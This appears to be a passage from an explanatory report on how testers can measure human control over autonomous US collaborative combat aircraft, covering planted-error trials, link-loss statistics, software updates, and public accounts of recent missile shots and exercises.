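Testers should time an intervention until the aircraft turns away or the launch sequence halts, not just until the operator presses a button. They also need to count the alerts that nobody answered, because the average response time leaves them out. If operators answer 90 out of 100 alerts in an average of 30 seconds and miss the other ten, the average is well within the 105-second deadline in the border example, even though operators failed to intervene in a tenth of the cases.

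The rate at which operators reject recommendations is easy to log, even in service, but hard to interpret. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, an operator who reviewed them all rejected 40 of the 50 wrong targets and 95 of the 950 right ones, or 13.5% of the total. An operator who rejected 13.5% at random would catch only about seven wrong targets. The rate is more useful if testers secretly make the software worse, because an operator who is checking the recommendations should then reject more of them.

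Testers should cut the link at awkward moments, such as between an approval and the launch, or during a turn towards a border. They should also cut only the commands or only the pictures, and restore contact halfway through the aircraft's stored plan. Simulated weapons make these trials safe to repeat. Some trials need the actual aircraft, because a fault like the Fire Scout's may not exist in the simulator's copy of the software.

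To measure fatigue, testers can plant errors early and late in a full-length shift and compare how many the same operators catch in each period. Half the operators should get one set of errors early and the other set late, and the other half should get them in the reverse order, so that a harder set is not mistaken for the effect of fatigue. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% with reasonable confidence takes a total of about 80 planted errors in each period across all operators.

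| Measurement | Example of a bad result |
|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Operators catch 50%, when commanders had assumed 80% |
| Time from alert to effective intervention | More than one intervention in 20 comes too late or never comes |
| Recommendations rejected | Operators reject right and wrong ones equally often, or reject no more when the software gets worse |
| Behaviour after the link is cut | The aircraft departs from its stored plan, or releases a simulated weapon on an expired approval |
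| Performance late in a shift | The catch rate falls from 80% in the first two hours to 60% in the last two |

These thresholds are illustrative. Commanders should set their own before the trials, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever the operators achieved. A single unauthorised weapon release should fail the system.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) also wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that surveys are often the only way to measure these. Surveys can help explain why an operator missed an error, but testers still need to count the missed errors. A high satisfaction score could even be a sign that operators defer too readily to the machine, as Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot they thought intelligent.

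### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose testers cut the link 300 times and the aircraft follows its plan every time. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault may simply not have appeared. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

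*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n*.

If an aircraft passes 300 link-loss trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. An aircraft that failed in 1% of link losses would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. If a fleet with that failure rate lost its links 1,000 times a year, then about ten times a year an aircraft would not do what its crew had planned.

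| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Testers would need about 170 further trials without a failure to bring it back to 1%. They also have to decide on the number of trials in advance, since a team that keeps testing until it gets a good result will eventually get one by chance.

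The formula assumes independent trials, which is often unrealistic when people are involved. If ten operators each do 30 trials, a careless operator may fail several of them. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials,

*n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*,

where *m* is the number of trials per operator and *ρ* measures how alike one operator's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *ρ* = 0.1, the 300 trials are worth only about 77, and the bound rises to about 4%. Recruiting more operators therefore helps more than giving the same ones more trials.

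Conditions matter in the same way. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over six kinds of weather and jamming, each kind gets 50 trials and a bound of 5.8%. Trials in clear air, however many, cannot establish how the aircraft behaves under a type of jamming that nobody tested.

### What a software update does to earlier results

Test results from before a software update describe a version that is no longer flying, so their value depends on what changed. If engineers only alter the colour of a map symbol, 300 successful link-loss trials remain good evidence of how the aircraft responds to a lost link, though the new colour could affect how quickly operators notice a problem. But if they rewrite the code that handles a lost link, a cautious tester would disregard those trials and run new ones.

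A software update can remove functions that used to work. According to DOT&E, the F-35's developers produced a cut-down version of its software, with some combat functions disabled, to make the fighter stable on new computer hardware. Earlier F-35s already had those functions in service, so test results from the older jets would have been misleading if applied to the newer ones.

The CCA's replaceable mission software multiplies the number of trials needed. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) describes how the Air Force tested Collins's software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44 in early 2026. The Air Force then took two airframes and three software suppliers into the next stage of development, according to Defense Daily's *General Atomics And Anduril Continue Into CCA EMD*. If every supplier's software eventually runs on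 both airframes, there will be six combinations. At 300 trials each, they would require 1,800 trials, or 7,200 a year if testers repeated them after quarterly updates.

No air force will run that many trials in flight. Testers can instead rerun a standard set of simulated trials after every update, and repeat live trials only for functions the update could affect. Engineers may misjudge which functions those are, so it is sensible to include a few live trials of functions they believe are unaffected.

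Simulated reruns cannot measure how operators respond to the new version of the software. People tend to watch more reliable automation less closely, so operators may catch a smaller share of errors with a better version than they did with the old one. Commanders therefore need new trials with people even when the software has improved.

### From simulation to live flight

Testers start with simulation because they can run thousands of trials cheaply, including ones that would be too dangerous in the air. The results depend on how well the simulator represents the aircraft, its sensors and its link, so testers have to compare its predictions with real flights. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because neither provided enough resources to check the models.

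Engineers can flight-test software on a substitute aircraft before the intended airframe is ready. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses for this kind of testing. From December 2022 to September 2023, a DARPA programme put AI pilots in control of it over 21 flights. In 2023, it flew simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said in 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights.

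That is encouraging evidence about the flying, but safety pilots on board have physical cues and immediate control that a remote operator lacks. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same version of the software.

In 2025 the US Navy used BQM-177A jet-powered target drones as stand-ins for its future CCA. According to Southern Maryland News Net, a demonstration in August tested the flight controls and basic autonomous behaviour. On 11 December, two of the drones flew from Point Mugu in California with Shield AI's Hivemind software. They received orders from a virtual F/A-18 to defend patrol areas, and responded when two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter.

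The December flight tested whether real aircraft could carry out a tactical order beyond their remote operator's sight, and it mixed real aircraft with simulated enemies at low cost. But the published account does not state whether a person was flying the virtual F/A-18, how quickly the leader could cancel an order, or whether anyone cut the link.

Tests of human control should include the crews who will later use the aircraft, because engineers and test pilots know its weaknesses better and may catch faults that those crews would miss. In spring 2026, members of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), became the first operators other than engineers or test pilots to control a CCA prototype independently. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* reports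 that they loaded weapons, started automatic taxiing and take-offs, and gave the aircraft tasks in flight, but it gives no error rates or response times.

### The YFQ-44A weapons campaign

In February 2026, the Air Force began flying CCAs with inert weapons. These flights tested the aircraft rather than anyone's control over it. DVIDS's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses* (2026), an official release, says the purpose was to check that the aircraft could carry weapons safely, that its structure was sound and that it worked with the weapons' systems. The release does not name the aircraft type, but the YFQ-44A's campaign began with such flights.

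In the next step, which was more relevant to human control, the testers checked in a simulated setting whether the data link between the aircraft and its weapon system carried out operator commands accurately, according to *Air Force Fires AIM-120 From YFQ-44A in Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program Milestone* (Bennet, 2026). This link is separate from the operator's own data link. A successful check shows that a command that reaches the aircraft also reaches the missile, but not that a command to hold fire would get through jamming or arrive in time.

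New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the human and the software each did when the YFQ-44A fired its AIM-120 at a digital target in July. Anduril's Lattice software found the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then released the missile. That would be approval control, which fits the narrower reading of General White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters".

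This account needs some caution because the official statements say only that a human operator decides on release, not that the operator is on the ground. New Atlas also calls the missile live, whereas an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that it was inert. The two descriptions may be compatible if "live" refers to a real launch and "inert" to a missile without a working warhead.

If New Atlas is right about the software, the shot is also weak evidence about the same airframe running Shield AI's software, as it had begun to do in flight earlier in the year. Both versions may share the part that waits for a person's approval, but the Air Force has not said so publicly.

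A more basic limitation is that the test had an obvious right answer. The testers had created the target and planned the shot, so the supervisor presumably expected to approve it. A supervisor who approved everything by reflex would have produced the same result as a careful one. To tell them apart, testers would need trials in which the supervisor should refuse, or should cancel an approved shot because of new information. The published accounts of the July test do not mention any such trials.

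### Other missile shots

The YFQ-42A's first shot, in November 2026, was also at a digital target, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). The aircraft released its missile from an internal bay. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) concentrates on the bay's stealth and aerodynamic advantages, and the company does not say who authorised the release.

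Two foreign aircraft had already hit physical targets. In November 2025, the Turkish company Baykar announced that one of them, its Kızılelma uninhabited fighter, had shot down a jet-powered target drone with a Gökdoğan missile. It is unclear from the announcement who authorised the shot.

In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile. It operated with an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft. According to Boeing, which makes the MQ-28, the fighter found and tracked the target, the three aircraft shared the data, and the MQ-28 received authorisation to fire from the E-7A. This test has the clearest public account of human authority of the four, and it suggests that the person who approves a shot does not have to be the pilot of the nearest fighter.

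| Aircraft and date | Target | Who authorised the release | What remained unproved about human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma, November 2025 | Physical drone | Unclear from the maker's announcement | Who could have stopped the shot, and until when |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | Physical drone | Someone aboard the E-7A, according to Boeing | Whether the E-7A's crew would notice a mistake in the fighter's data |
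| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Digital | Supervisor on the ground, according to New Atlas | Whether a fighter pilot in combat could make the same decision in time |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Digital | Not stated by the manufacturer | Whether the operator could cancel after the launch sequence had begun |

A physical target is a harder test of sensors and missile guidance than a digital one, but not necessarily a harder test of the operator. On a closed range, the operator knows that the drone is the target and that no airliner will appear in its place. A digital target can be better for testing judgment, because testers can turn it into a friendly aircraft at the last second without endangering anyone.

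These four shots also cannot be counted as four trials of one system, because they involved different aircraft and chains of command. Each is a single success, so the earlier formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. Engineers learn much more from the measurements they take during a shot than from its success, but those measurements are not public.

### Emerald Flag and other exercises

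Exercises include distractions that a planned missile shot leaves out. In July 2026, the Experimental Operations Unit flew YFQ-44As alongside crewed aircraft and in simulated scenarios at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that crews also practised refuelling, loading inert missiles and relaunching the aircraft.

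The Air Force's operational test centre collected data at Creech. Its commander said that exercises run by operators could provide evidence for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. Early evidence is useful because designers can change the system more easily at that stage. But in an exercise meant mainly to practise operations, planted errors and deliberate link cuts may seem like interruptions, so testers would have to insist on them.

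Emerald Flag in Florida is the CCAs' first exercise with a large mixed force. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on 3 December that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had just flown there from Nevada. The Air Force had published no results by then. The exercise usually concentrates on networks and command, so it is a good opportunity to see whether orders reach the aircraft when many others are using the same airwaves.

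Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said in September that the CCAs would take part in their first live demonstration of a complete attack sequence. He wanted to know whether the radio and "the button I push to say 'target'" worked. A test of human control would also need to check whether the operator can stop an attack.

Bartlett also hoped the exercise would build trust in the CCA. But a week of good performance with no planted errors would not teach pilots when the software fails. Results from Emerald Flag would be more informative if they included the pilots' mistakes as well as the missions completed.

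### What official auditors have published

DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 has no chapter on the CCA, partly because of timing. When the fiscal year ended in September 2025, the YFQ-42A had been flying for about a month and the YFQ-44A had not begun flight tests.

The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes but does not include an individual assessment of the CCA either. Neither office appears to have published findings on how well people control the CCA's autonomous functions. They may have examined the programme in classified or internal work, so the lack of public findings is not evidence for or against a problem.

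An audit might look for the problems that DOT&E has found in testing generally. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E assessed the adequacy of testing in 26 system evaluations and judged it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the shortfalls included test systems that differed from the ones in service, poor simulations and too little data. The first is a particular risk for the CCA because its software can be replaced. DOT&E also reports that test ranges cannot fully handle long-range attacks by several networked systems working together, which is how the Air Force intends to use these aircraft.

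The Air Force placed its production orders in June 2026, a month before the first missile shot and six months before Emerald Flag. Ordering early gives the testers more aircraft, and engineers can still change the software. But it makes some faults more expensive to fix, such as a cockpit with too little room for a clear display. DOT&E's next annual report would normally cover the year to September 2026, which includes the July shot and the Creech exercise but not the YFQ-42A's shot or Emerald Flag.
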